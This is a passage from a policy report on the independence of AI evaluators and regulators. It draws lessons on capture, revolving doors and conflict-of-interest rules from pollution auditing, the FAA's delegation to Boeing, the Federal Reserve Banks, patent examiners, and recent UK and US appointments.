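Thousands of companies issue ordinary bonds, so a credit rating agency can lose one of them without much harm. But a handful of banks arranged most of the mortgage deals, so losing one was expensive. An AI evaluator paid by frontier developers would be in a similar position, with perhaps ten possible customers. METR avoids this problem by taking no money from developers, though it still depends on them for access.

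A field experiment in India suggests a way to reduce the problem while keeping private auditors. In Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial, run with the state regulator, that covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants also cut their pollution.

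The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the random assignment, the central payment or the repeat measurements mattered most. A chimney reading is also easier to repeat than a test of whether a model is deceiving people. Still, the trial is better evidence than the usual arguments about incentives, and an AI regulator could copy all three measures. The regulator would need some testers of its own, or a rival evaluator, to repeat the tests.

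### The FAA and the 737 MAX

The FAA, which regulates American aviation, goes further and lets a manufacturer's own employees do part of its checking. It has relied on these employees for decades because it could never hire enough engineers to examine every part of an airliner. At the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system, and an FAA office of roughly 40 people supervised them.

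Two of the new planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a single sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had made the software much more powerful late in the plane's development. An international panel of aviation regulators found that FAA staff had received only fragmented information about MCAS, and that the office supervising Boeing had too few experienced engineers. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software.

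The delegates' position made it harder for them to object. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a House committee obtained, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the delegates individually and banned companies from interfering with their work. It kept delegation, presumably because the FAA still couldn't have done the work alone.

None of the AI arrangements goes as far as Boeing's, since the staff of METR and even Accenture work for someone other than the developer. The nearest equivalent is a regulator that accepts a developer's internal test results, which any short-staffed office might do. As with the late change to MCAS, a developer might give a model new tools or further training after the evaluators had finished, and an official who read only their report might never learn that it described an older version.

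### Should separate bodies write the standards and run the tests?

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy address several of these problems in their article for the Council on Foreign Relations. They accept that a FINRA-style body could be a reasonable choice, but would separate the organisation and funding of three jobs from the start: writing the standards, building the testing infrastructure, and evaluating the models.

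One proposal would keep industry money from influencing the standards that define "safe" and "tested". Companies could instead pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an AI engineering group that could make the tools available to every evaluator. A developer's competitors and critics could then use the tools it helped fund. The evaluators would be separate from the groups that set the standards and build the tools, so they couldn't keep a customer by making a test easier to pass.

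This would have removed one weakness of the rating agencies, which designed their methods and sold the results. It wouldn't by itself stop a developer from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. To prevent that, the regulator would probably need to assign evaluators and pay them from a pool, as in Gujarat. Anthropic has said that by 15 December it will propose ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

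The paper also warns that a board can drift away from public priorities even when public members outnumber the industry's representatives, because the public members may acquire new interests over time. A body with early access to every frontier model would also be a prime target for spies. METR reported two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they got no sensitive information. A central body would hold far more valuable secrets and would need security staff able to protect them.

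Dividing the work among three bodies also makes staffing harder, and the proposal doesn't solve this. Each body would need people who understand frontier evaluations, and all three would recruit from the same few hundred people. A government might reasonably begin with the standards body, because private evaluators already exist and some testing tools, such as UK AISI's Inspect, are free to use.

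### How much expertise would the government still need?

In the earlier example of 20 model reviews a year, the regulator needed about 21 full-time staff to do everything itself. If five licensed evaluators did the reviews instead, the regulator would still have to read their reports, repeat some of their work and inspect the evaluators. The figures below are also assumptions, including that the regulator repeats one review in five in full.

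| Task | Person-days a year |
|---|---|
| Reading 20 reports, at 30 person-days each | 600 |
| Repeating 4 reviews, at 232 person-days each | 928 |
| Inspecting 5 evaluators, at 60 person-days each | 300 |
| Total | 1,828 |

That comes to just over eight full-time staff, about 60 per cent fewer than before. CAISSI, with 20 to 30 employees, could manage this workload more easily than the full set of reviews. The estimate excludes investigating incidents and defending decisions in court, which would be needed with or without delegation.

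The evaluators would still need about 21 people for the original reviews, so they and the government together would employ more experts than a regulator working alone. Delegation avoids the government's pay and hiring rules but doesn't increase the supply of specialists. Most of the government's eight experts would also have to be senior, since a junior engineer is unlikely to spot what an experienced evaluator has left out.

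Cutting the repeat reviews would be a mistake, even though a regulator could then get by with about four people and a legislature looking for savings would probably suggest it. Officials would use the repeats to find out whether an evaluator had become careless, and the government's own testers would stay in practice by doing them.

Hands-on practice matters most when the government has to take back work it has delegated. After the MAX crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX and had its own inspectors issue them instead. It returned part of this job to Boeing only in September 2025. The FAA could take over because it still employed people who knew how to inspect an airliner. An AI regulator with no practising testers of its own couldn't credibly threaten to take away its main evaluator's licence, because nobody would be left to review the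 next model.

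## What happens when regulated firms help choose their regulators?

Somebody has to choose the people in charge, whether a government hires its experts, borrows them or delegates the work. Frontier developers know most of the candidates because they have employed them, funded them or worked alongside them. This gives officials a good reason to ask developers for advice. The danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public.

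### How much say can a firm have?

A regulated firm's role in choosing its regulators can range from suggesting a few candidates to making the appointment itself. The table lists the main channels of influence, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Channel | What the firm controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying names | Whom officials think of | Altman's offer in 2023 |
| Endorsing or opposing a candidate | The political cost of an appointment | Bank lobby groups against Saule Omarova in 2021 |
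| Being the only source of applicants | The experience and habits of everyone who applies | Frontier AI testing, increasingly |
| Sitting on the selection panel | Some of the votes | Bankers at the Federal Reserve Banks until 2010 |
| Choosing the head outright | The appointment | Founders of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI |

Altman's offer to recommend people to the Senate was a weak form of influence. He named nobody, and senators could have ignored any list he sent. But a list carries more weight with people who have no other list to consult. Kennedy had begun his questions by asking the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress don't understand AI, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript.

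Firms can also try to stop an appointment. In 2021 President Biden nominated Saule Omarova, a law professor at Cornell, to run the office that supervises national banks. Bank trade groups opposed her, and she withdrew after several Democratic senators turned against her. Republicans had also attacked her Soviet upbringing, so it is hard to say how much the banks' opposition mattered.

A firm can influence a regulator without lobbying if everyone who applies to work there learned the job at the firm. The article for the Council on Foreign Relations warns that the expertise to test frontier models has increasingly moved into private companies. A government that recruits only from three developers can choose among candidates, but they will all have learned the same way of working.

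The founders of the Standards Authority would have strong influence over who leads it. The working group has reportedly considered several well-known people for chief executive. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a plan without government oversight, so presumably no public official could veto the founders' choice. This is less alarming than it sounds because the chief executive would not legally be a regulator. A famous chief executive with a reputation to protect might also be stricter than the founders expect.

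Developers already choose their own evaluators. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) raised this point in September about the evaluators the two companies were selecting. An evaluator chosen by a developer can still be honest, as METR's public disagreement with Anthropic suggests, but the developer could have chosen a different one.

Reserving board seats for outsiders helps only if the people who fill them are independent of the developers. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Fortune (2026) assumed that the developers would have seats too. If the developers also nominated the independent experts, they could choose the ones they found easiest to work with.

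### The theory of capture

The best-known theory is from University of Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he concluded that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson quotes this line in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) to argue against writing special laws for AI.

Stigler argued that a favourable rule may be worth millions to each of a few firms while costing each member of the public very little, so the firms organise and the public mostly doesn't. He expected firms with enough political power to ask above all for limits on new competitors, and used occupational licensing as one of his examples.

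By this logic, a large developer might prefer a regulator who demands expensive tests to a more lenient one, if it can afford the tests and a start-up can't. Aidan Gomez of Cohere made roughly this accusation when he called the large American developers a cartel.

Dickinson proposes relying mostly on general laws against fraud and harm, which courts apply case by case. That would leave no AI agency for firms to capture. But courts would act mainly after the damage was done, which is a poor way to deal with a catastrophe.

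Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006) defines capture broadly as any process by which special interests affect what the state does, and narrowly as the process by which regulated monopolies end up manipulating the agencies that are supposed to control them. Under the broad definition, almost any successful lobbying counts, including lobbying for a good rule. The narrow definition is more useful for judging an appointment because it requires the firm to have gained some hold over the regulator.

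Who chooses a regulator seems to affect what the regulator does. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate found that electricity prices were lower in American states where voters elect electricity regulators than in states where politicians appoint them. This doesn't prove that appointed regulators serve the industry, since low prices can also mean too little investment in the network. Even if it did, few people would want to elect the head of an AI testing office.

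### Why an appointee might favour the firms

The simplest explanation is selection, in which a firm recommends people who already agree with it and one of them gets the job. Nobody has to bribe or pressure the appointee, who acts on beliefs they held all along. Selection is hard to detect because the appointee has no secret to disclose.

Gratitude could add to the effect. In *You Owe Me* (2017), Ulrike Malmendier and Klaus Schmidt ran experiments in which people chose between two producers on somebody else's behalf. A small gift from one producer made people favour that producer, even though the person they were choosing for bore the cost. A recommendation for a major post is worth far more than those gifts, but officials, unlike the people in the experiments, have professional standards and colleagues to answer to.

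Officials can also pick up an industry's outlook through everyday contact. ProMarket describes how this might happen at the SEC, the US securities regulator. The agency's lawyers deal constantly with the lawyers who defend companies, and many later join them, but they have little direct contact with the lawyers who sue companies on behalf of investors. They may come to share the defence lawyers' dislike of such suits without noticing. An AI official who talks to developers every day and rarely meets anyone harmed by a model could similarly come to share the developers' outlook.

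Regulators may also depend on the industry for information. A developer knows how it trained a model and which tests went badly, but a regulator may know only what the developer submits. An appointee whom the developer recommended may be inclined to call old colleagues for an explanation. That can save weeks, but the regulator will usually get the company's version.

Finally, an official may hope for a job with the firm later. The movement of people between a regulator and the firms it regulates, in either direction, is called the revolving door. Ben Lourie, who studied stock analysts hired by companies they had covered, explains in Chicago Booth Review's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* that an analyst who wants such a job may become more optimistic about the company without any bargain, because the company already knows what the analyst thinks of it and has little reason to hire a pessimist.

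### An illustrative shortlist

Selection can have a large effect even when every candidate is honest and capable. The following example uses hypothetical numbers.

Suppose 20 equally competent people could run an AI agency, and they are ranked by strictness from 1 (most lenient) to 20 (strictest). If the government picked one at random, the appointee's rank would average 10.5. If one developer proposed the three most lenient candidates and the government picked at random from those three, the average would fall to 2.

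The government then asks for more names. A rival developer proposes the next three most lenient. A group of academics, who care little about strictness, proposes numbers 7, 10 and 13. Civil society groups propose the three strictest.

| Who has proposed names | Ranks on the list | Average rank of the appointee |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice from all 20) | 1–20 | 10.5 |
| One developer | 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 |
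| Two developers | 1–6 | 3.5 |
| Two developers and academics | 1–7, 10, 13 | 5.7 |
| Two developers, academics and civil society | 1–7, 10, 13, 18, 19, 20 | 9.0 |

Adding the rival barely raises the average, because both developers want a lenient regulator. Adding academics and civil society brings it most of the way back to 10.5, but not all the way, because developers still supplied half the names.

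A real developer wouldn't know the candidates' strictness so precisely. If it could only tell the lenient half from the strict half, and proposed any three people from the lenient half, the average would be 5.5. It might also avoid the most lenient people in case they looked like stooges.

The government could also choose deliberately. An official who wanted a strict regulator and could recognise one would pick number 3 from the single developer's list and number 20 from the full list, while an official who wanted a lenient regulator would pick number 1 from either. A wider list therefore gives the official more choice, but doesn't guarantee that the choice will be a good one.

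Letting firms object to candidates can do as much damage as letting them nominate candidates. If one developer could block the three strictest candidates, a random choice from the remaining 17 would average 9. If five developers could each block three, only the five most lenient would be left, with an average of 3. Firms rarely have a formal veto, but a large company has one in practice if a politician drops every candidate it dislikes.

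### Evidence from patent examiners

The best evidence on regulators' later jobs comes from *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018), which studies the US patent office. Its examiners decide whether inventors get patents, and many leave to join the law firms that file the applications. The paper links more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

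They found that examiners who left for these firms granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents (8.5 to 11.9 percentage points) to their future employers than to other firms. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so examiners could hardly have picked the easy ones. The result also held when the researchers compared each examiner's decisions on different firms, which rules out that these examiners were just generous to everyone.

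Tabakovic and Wollmann tested in several ways whether examiners had simply liked a firm's work and later applied there, with no thought of a job at the time of the decision. They found that examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, and these firms might also have hired them. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners.

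One test looks at where examiners went to university. Examiners who left the office often took jobs near where they had studied, and while still examiners they had been more generous to firms in that area. Those who stayed showed no such pattern. The examiners had all finished their degrees before they saw any applications, so the applications can't have caused their preference for working near their old university.

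Patents that went to an examiner's future employer were also of lower quality. They received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations in later patents, a common sign that an invention mattered less. But only 7 per cent of the applications came before an examiner who later moved to a law firm, so the effect on the whole system was much smaller than these figures might suggest. Tabakovic and Wollmann also stress that the pattern can arise without an explicit deal.

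### Evidence that points the other way

Ambitious officials might instead be tougher, to show their skill to future employers. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) tested both possibilities on 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About a third of the lawyers left for private law firms, according to The New York Times.

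deHaan and colleagues measured toughness by results, such as how much of investors' losses the SEC recovered and whether it named the chief executive as a defendant. Overall, the lawyers who moved to private firms had been at least as tough as the others, and often tougher. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC apparently wants to hire a formidable opponent.

The study did find some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. An early draft, described by IR Magazine, also gave some support to the idea that lawyers eased off in their last year at the SEC. And the data cover only cases that the SEC brought, so they would not include any case a lawyer never opened as a favour to a future employer's client.

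In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used a large set of published CVs to trace the careers of federal and state bank regulators. They found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what one would expect if banks mainly hired regulators as a reward for leniency.

The study's findings suggest that banks pay for knowledge of the rules, which is worth most when the rules are complicated and strictly enforced. This raises another worry, that regulators might make rules more complicated than necessary to increase their own value to banks. The study measured staff movements, not individual decisions, so it can't rule out that particular examiners did favours for banks.

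Lucca, Seru and Trebbi also worked with Sumit Agarwal on a study of state-chartered banks, which federal and state examiners take turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. The researchers found no sign that the revolving door explained the states' leniency. State regulators seemed to worry more about the local economy, so officials can be lenient even when they aren't hoping for a job in the industry.

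A similar effect exists among private evaluators, though it is smaller than the one on patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite a 2016 study by Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, which found that credit analysts gave companies they later joined ratings about a tenth of a standard deviation higher. Elisabeth Kempf found much the same for another group of analysts, but the analysts who moved were more accurate overall. If such moves had been banned, the rating agencies might therefore have lost some of their better analysts.

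### Newer studies and people who arrive from industry

Most research on the revolving door concerns people who leave a regulator, but an industry that helps choose its regulators exerts its influence earlier, when they are hired. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive and look instead at the heads of the SEC's divisions, who may bring an industry's cultural biases with them. A division head sets priorities for hundreds of people, so one biased appointment could have more effect than many junior lawyers hoping for industry jobs.

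The revolving door is also more common at some agencies than at others. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo examined the careers of 6,430 directors and senior executives at large American companies in the S&P 500, and found that 495 of them, or 7.7 per cent, had worked in government (*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). Of these, 83 came from the armed forces and 65 from the Federal Reserve, but few or none came from the Federal Aviation Administration. Only 128 of the 495 moved to a company in the sector where they had worked as officials.

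These figures cover only the top positions at large companies. They wouldn't include an engineer who left the Commerce Department's AI testing centre for an ordinary research job at Google, or anyone at a developer outside the S&P 500.

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), one of two studies that deal directly with AI. Agenda-setting, meaning company influence over which problems policymakers discuss, came up most often, in 15 interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, the capture of academic research in 10 and information management in nine. Seven experts mentioned cultural capture through status, where officials defer to people they admire, and seven mentioned media influence.

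These six channels don't include appointments, perhaps because the United States had no AI regulator to appoint when the interviews took place. Seventeen interviews can show what informed people worry about, but not how often it happens.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence than the others, and universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This suggests that companies were not overwhelming officials with technical evidence in their comments, though comments are only one way of supplying information.

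Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not how AI companies capture regulators. The finding is useful but narrow, because a company that can call the head of an agency has little need to make its case through footnotes in a public comment, and private calls leave no record for researchers to count.

### What carries over to an AI regulator

None of these studies compares regulators whom firms recommended with regulators whom they didn't. The evidence on later jobs is therefore much stronger than the evidence on nominations, and the case against letting firms nominate regulators rests mostly on theory and the arithmetic of shortlists.

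An AI official would probably face more temptation than a patent examiner. Tabakovic and Wollmann put an examiner's pay after two years at roughly $75,000 to $104,000, and law firms' offers at about $100,000 to $160,000. Moving to a law firm would raise the examiner's pay by perhaps a third or a half, while a specialist at the top of the General Schedule could earn more than two and a half times as much at the median AI company. Patent examiners could also choose among many law firms, whereas an AI official who angered one of ten developers would lose a tenth of the obvious employers.

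The type of work also matters, because the hope of a later job is a bigger worry for the officials who make decisions than for the people who run the tests. A tester who breaks a developer's safeguards has shown the skill that its safety team wants to hire, so testers might behave like the SEC's lawyers. An official who refuses a licence shows no comparable skill and may cost the company billions.

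An AI regulator would also make too few decisions for anyone to detect the problem statistically. Suppose its officials normally approved 63 per cent of models, the share of patent applications that succeeded, but those who hoped for a job approved 73 per cent. A study would need nearly 700 decisions, half from each group, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At 20 reviews a year, that would take more than 30 years. Outsiders would have to judge the written reasons for each decision instead.

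### Bankers and the Federal Reserve Banks

The United States has let banks help choose their supervisors for over a century. Twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks inspect many of the country's banks on behalf of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors. Each Reserve Bank has a president and nine directors. The local member banks elect three directors to represent themselves and three to represent the public. The Board of Governors appoints the other three, who also represent the public.

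Until 2010 all nine directors chose the president, subject to the Board's approval. Banks elected six of the nine, and three of those six were usually bankers. The arrangement made some sense in 1913, when the system's founders needed banks to join and wanted people who understood banking.

The financial crisis made letting banks help choose their supervisors look much worse. In late 2008 the New York Fed, which supervises some of the largest banks, needed a new president. The chair of its board, Stephen Friedman, led the search while he was a director and shareholder of Goldman Sachs, which had just come under the Fed's supervision. The directors chose William Dudley, formerly Goldman's chief US economist. Friedman resigned as chair in May 2009 after press reports about his Goldman shares.

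Dudley was an obvious candidate in any case, since he already ran the New York Fed's market operations and was deeply involved in the response to the crisis. He also commissioned a frank review of its supervision of banks from David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, who found that staff deferred too much to the banks. One employee told Beim they had seen the capture set in within three weeks of starting work. Staff throughout the organisation shared this outlook, so replacing the president would not have fixed the problem.

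In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress narrowed the bankers' role in choosing the head of the New York Fed. An earlier Senate version would have let the president of the United States make the choice, with the Senate's approval. The final law instead took the vote away from the three directors who represent the banks. The other six now choose the head, and the Federal Reserve Board must still approve their choice. The banks elect three of those six, though they can't pick anyone who works for a bank, so the share of votes held by directors whom the banks elected fell only from two-thirds to a half.

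The change didn't alter where candidates came from. By 2016 three of the twelve presidents had worked at Goldman Sachs, which suggests that changing who votes has limited effect if the candidates keep coming from the same few firms. But one of the three, Neel Kashkari in Minneapolis, proposed that year that the biggest banks should hold far more capital, which the banks strongly opposed. His example is a reason not to judge people only by their old employer.

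The Federal Reserve precedent supports giving an AI agency a public veto over any appointment that developers influence, because the Board's approval was the main protection even before 2010. It gives less support to a formal role for developers, because three developers could agree on a candidate much more easily than the Federal Reserve System's member banks, which number more than a thousand and often disagree along lines of size.

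### The case for asking the industry

Developers are often the best judges of which candidates are competent. They have seen candidates run difficult tests, argue with managers and admit mistakes, often on unpublished work. A new agency with no specialist on its staff could easily mistake a confident speaker for a good scientist. Developers also have a selfish reason to want competent officials, who would be less likely to delay a model over a faulty test or leak its secrets.

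The illustrative shortlist doesn't show this benefit because all the candidates in the example are equally competent. If only the ten even-numbered candidates could do the job and officials couldn't tell which they were, a random choice would produce an incompetent head half the time. A developer that named the three most lenient competent people, numbers 2, 4 and 6, would guarantee a competent head with an average rank of 4. Some governments might reasonably prefer that to a 50% chance of an incompetent head.

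Officials could get most of the benefit with less of the drawback by asking for more names. If the developer had to name all ten competent people, their average rank would be 11. The developer might leave out the strictest people, but a rival or a university could point out who was missing. Officials could also ask developers only whether a candidate can do the work, and let others judge whether the candidate should get the job.

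Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* similarly argues that developers' expertise should inform rules, but that those who might gain from weak oversight should not write them. The group campaigns for stronger regulation, but this position is moderate and applies equally well to appointments. Developers could suggest candidates and provide references without voting on who is appointed.

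A 1972 law requires American agencies to keep their committees of outside advisers fairly balanced in the views they represent. The Environmental Protection Agency invites public nominations for its Science Advisory Board and publishes candidates' names for comment. An AI agency could also publish who nominated each candidate and whether the nominator had ever employed or funded them.

Disclosure will deter some good candidates who don't want their present employer to know they applied. The agency could therefore publish only the shortlist, or only the name of the person it appoints and who recommended them. Even this limited disclosure would have made Altman's offer fairly harmless. The Senate could have accepted his list, published it, and asked Marcus and Montgomery for theirs.

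## Which conflict-of-interest rules protect a regulator, and what do they cost it?

Conflict-of-interest rules cover an official's money, past employers and future ones. They deal with ties that publishing who recommended an official doesn't address, such as owning a developer's shares or hoping for a job there. They don't protect an official whom the government distrusts for political reasons, although politicians may call that distrust a conflict of interest.

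### Rules about money

Ethics officials can't act on an interest they don't know about, so most systems start with disclosure. Senior American officials file a public form that lists their debts, outside posts and assets, with assets valued in broad bands. An engineer at a testing office would more likely file a confidential version. EU staff must declare possible conflicts before they start work and report any that arise later.

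British civil servants declare relevant interests to their department, which might not publish them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Declarations of interest for Matt Clifford and Saul Klein* (2024) responds to a freedom of information request about two office-holders. The requester said both owned shares in the AI company Faculty. The department disclosed only part of the information requested.

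An official with a financial interest may have to stand aside from certain decisions, which is called recusal. Section 208 of the US federal criminal code forbids officials to work on a "particular matter" that would have a direct and predictable effect on their own finances or those of a spouse, a young child, a current outside employer or a company with which they are negotiating for a job. Particular matters include a licence application, an investigation, and a rule aimed at a small group of companies, but not broad policy that affects the whole economy. A wilful breach can bring up to five years in prison.

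In Britain, recusal rests mainly on codes of conduct, and departments work out the details for each person. EU staff must tell their institution about a personal interest in a case, and the institution can then give the case to someone else.

Selling the asset, known as divestment, removes the conflict of interest. Some American regulators require it for whole categories of shares. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, bars many of its staff from owning shares in the companies it regulates. EU staff may not keep a stake in a company under their institution's authority if the stake is large enough to compromise their independence.

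Selling investments can produce a large tax bill, but American law lets officials who have to sell defer the federal capital gains tax. The official can ask the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate of divestiture before the sale. If the official then puts the proceeds into US government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days, no tax is due until the official sells those. Part-time special government employees can't use this relief. Britain has no equivalent.

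A waiver lets an official keep an asset and still work on matters that affect it. Under section 208, whoever appointed the official can grant one after deciding that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the official's integrity. The agency should normally consult the Office of Government Ethics but doesn't need its agreement.

### Rules about past and future employers

A new American official should normally stay out of cases involving a company they worked for in the past year, even if they own none of its shares. The agency can authorise an exception if it needs the person badly enough. Biden had political appointees promise to stay out of their former employers' cases for two years, but Trump revoked that pledge in January 2025. Britain and the EU mostly decide case by case whether an official must stay out.

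American rules restrict former officials' dealings with the government more than their choice of employer. A former official can never represent a company before the government on a specific case they worked on, and senior officials can't contact their old agency on a company's behalf for a year after leaving. But an official who licensed a developer's model could usually go to work for that developer immediately. They could even advise new colleagues on how to handle the regulator, as long as they revealed no confidential information and someone else contacted the agency.

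Banking has a stricter rule. A senior examiner who has had lead responsibility for a bank can't take a job there for a year after leaving the government. Congress could write the same rule for officials who review AI developers.

For up to two years after leaving government, British officials may need permission to take a new job, depending on their rank. Permission can come with a waiting period or a ban on lobbying, but the rules have little legal force. *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* covers the case of Sunak, who was prime minister when UK AISI began. It describes Anthropic as a stakeholder of the British government, which signed an agreement with the company in February 2025, after Sunak left office. The advisory committee let him become a senior advisor to Anthropic but barred him from lobbying the government for the company until two years after he left office.

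For two years after leaving, EU staff must report new jobs to their institution. It can forbid a job that relates to their last three years' work and could damage its interests, but may be reluctant to do so. In 2020 the European Ombudsman criticised the European Banking Authority for letting its executive director, Adam Farkas, leave to run a bank lobby group when it could have stopped him.

### An engineer with unsold shares

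In this hypothetical example, an engineer leaves Developer A, a private company, to join a federal regulator that oversees A and three rivals, B, C and D. The engineer owns shares in A that cost $400,000 and are now worth $4 million.

The engineer may also have unvested shares, which they would usually lose on leaving. A might offer to hand these over early as a favour, knowing the engineer is going into government. If the early shares were outside A's normal pay scheme and worth more than $10,000, the engineer would have to stay out of A's cases for two years.

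The engineer could keep the $4 million of shares and stand aside from A's cases, but would then have little to do. If the regulator refuses B a licence, some of B's customers will probably move to A, and A's shares will be worth more. Nobody has to know how much more, because the law requires only a close causal link and a real possibility of gain or loss. With only four competitors, ethics officials would find both in many licensing decisions. A testing rule for all four developers would also affect A, so the engineer couldn't help to write it.

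| Matter | While holding shares in A | After selling, within a year of leaving A | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's licence | Barred | Barred unless the agency authorises it | Allowed |
| B's licence, if the decision would predictably affect A | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| A minor incident at B with no likely effect on A | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A testing rule for all four developers | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |

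Developers' investments in each other complicate this further. Google owns a stake in Anthropic, for example, so an official with shares in Google's parent company might have a financial interest in Anthropic's licence even if the two companies didn't compete.

The engineer therefore has to sell all the shares in A, along with any in B, C or D. If the shares traded on a stock exchange, the engineer could sell them the same day, or even keep a few. Federal rules let an official work on a company's case while holding up to $15,000 of its listed shares, or up to $25,000 if the case is about another company but affects this one. These exemptions don't cover private shares, so even $5,000 of shares in A would require a waiver or a sale.

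Private shares are also harder to sell. The engineer may need A's consent or have to wait until A next organises a sale for its staff. If A lists on a stock exchange, employees typically can't sell for about six months afterwards. The engineer can't work on most licensing cases until the sale goes through, so A has some control over how soon the engineer can start regulating A's rivals.

The sale would produce a gain of $3.6 million. At the top federal rate of 23.8 per cent, the tax would be about $857,000, more than four years' pay at the General Schedule maximum. A full-time official with a certificate of divestiture could defer the tax for years, but an engineer who joined as a special government employee would owe it straight away.

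After selling the shares, the engineer can work on cases involving B, C and D immediately, but should stay out of A's cases until a year after leaving A. This restriction is manageable for a regulator. If it had 20 specialists, five from each developer, and all had arrived within the past year, 15 could still work on any given case. If all 20 had kept their shares, the regulator might have nobody to handle a disputed licence.

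### Collin Burns

Burns seems to have dealt with his financial interest before he started. He had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before the Commerce Department chose him to run CAISI in April 2026. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report, based on anonymous sources, that Burns started work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. According to the Post, officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, which had been fighting with the administration, and one source said some senior White House figures had not heard about his selection in advance.

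A Commerce Department official told The Daily Signal that the department had decided to move in a different direction, and thanked Burns for being willing to serve. Sources told the outlet that this happened while Burns was still being onboarded. The Daily Signal first reported that Burns would leave CAISI, but later removed that statement.

The two accounts differ on whether Burns had really started the job, though both could be partly true, since a new director spends the first week on paperwork. But the department gave no reason for changing its mind, while the Post's sources blamed Burns's connection to Anthropic. So did Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who wrote the plan for private governance. Ball said Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job.

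A past employer can be a fair objection. Burns would normally have had to stay out of Anthropic's cases for a year, which is awkward for the head of a testing centre when Anthropic has just announced a model as important as Mythos. A deputy could have handled those cases, but neither account mentions anyone considering this, or any concern about Burns's time at OpenAI. The Defense Department had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to give it unrestricted use of its technology. This looks like political disfavour, which Burns could not have removed by selling shares or recusing himself.

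### Matt Clifford

Clifford had an employer with a current interest in his decisions. He had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, since 2022. He had also advised the prime minister on AI and written the government's plan for using it. On 2 September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic as managing director for international affairs and would stay on at ARIA. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* describes the job as leading the company's work with governments outside North America, as part of a policy team of 70. Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* calls it full-time.

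Officials had known about Clifford's plans for a month. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told Parliament in a letter that they learned of the plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards with the department's top civil servant in August. Clifford would stand aside from decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic, and there would be protections against using information from ARIA to Anthropic's advantage. Anthropic also pointed out that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decide on purchases and on spending within programmes, according to *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* (Figueiredo, 2026).

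A chair who doesn't choose grants does have fewer chances to favour a company, but still helps set the agency's direction and oversees the executives who choose them. Much of ARIA's research involves AI, so it would often be hard to say which decisions could benefit an AI developer.

Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the government on 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026). She asked whether the government would ever find a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve. Clifford decided on 6 September to step down. According to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), The Guardian described him as forced out under pressure from senior MPs, while Clifford presented it as his own decision, taken so that his new job would not distract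 from ARIA's work.

McDonald let Clifford stay until 6 November under stricter safeguards. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic, and Clifford had to stand aside from any decision that might affect the AI sector in a way that disproportionately helped the company. He also had to make sure his position didn't support Anthropic's fundraising or public profile. ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the safeguards.

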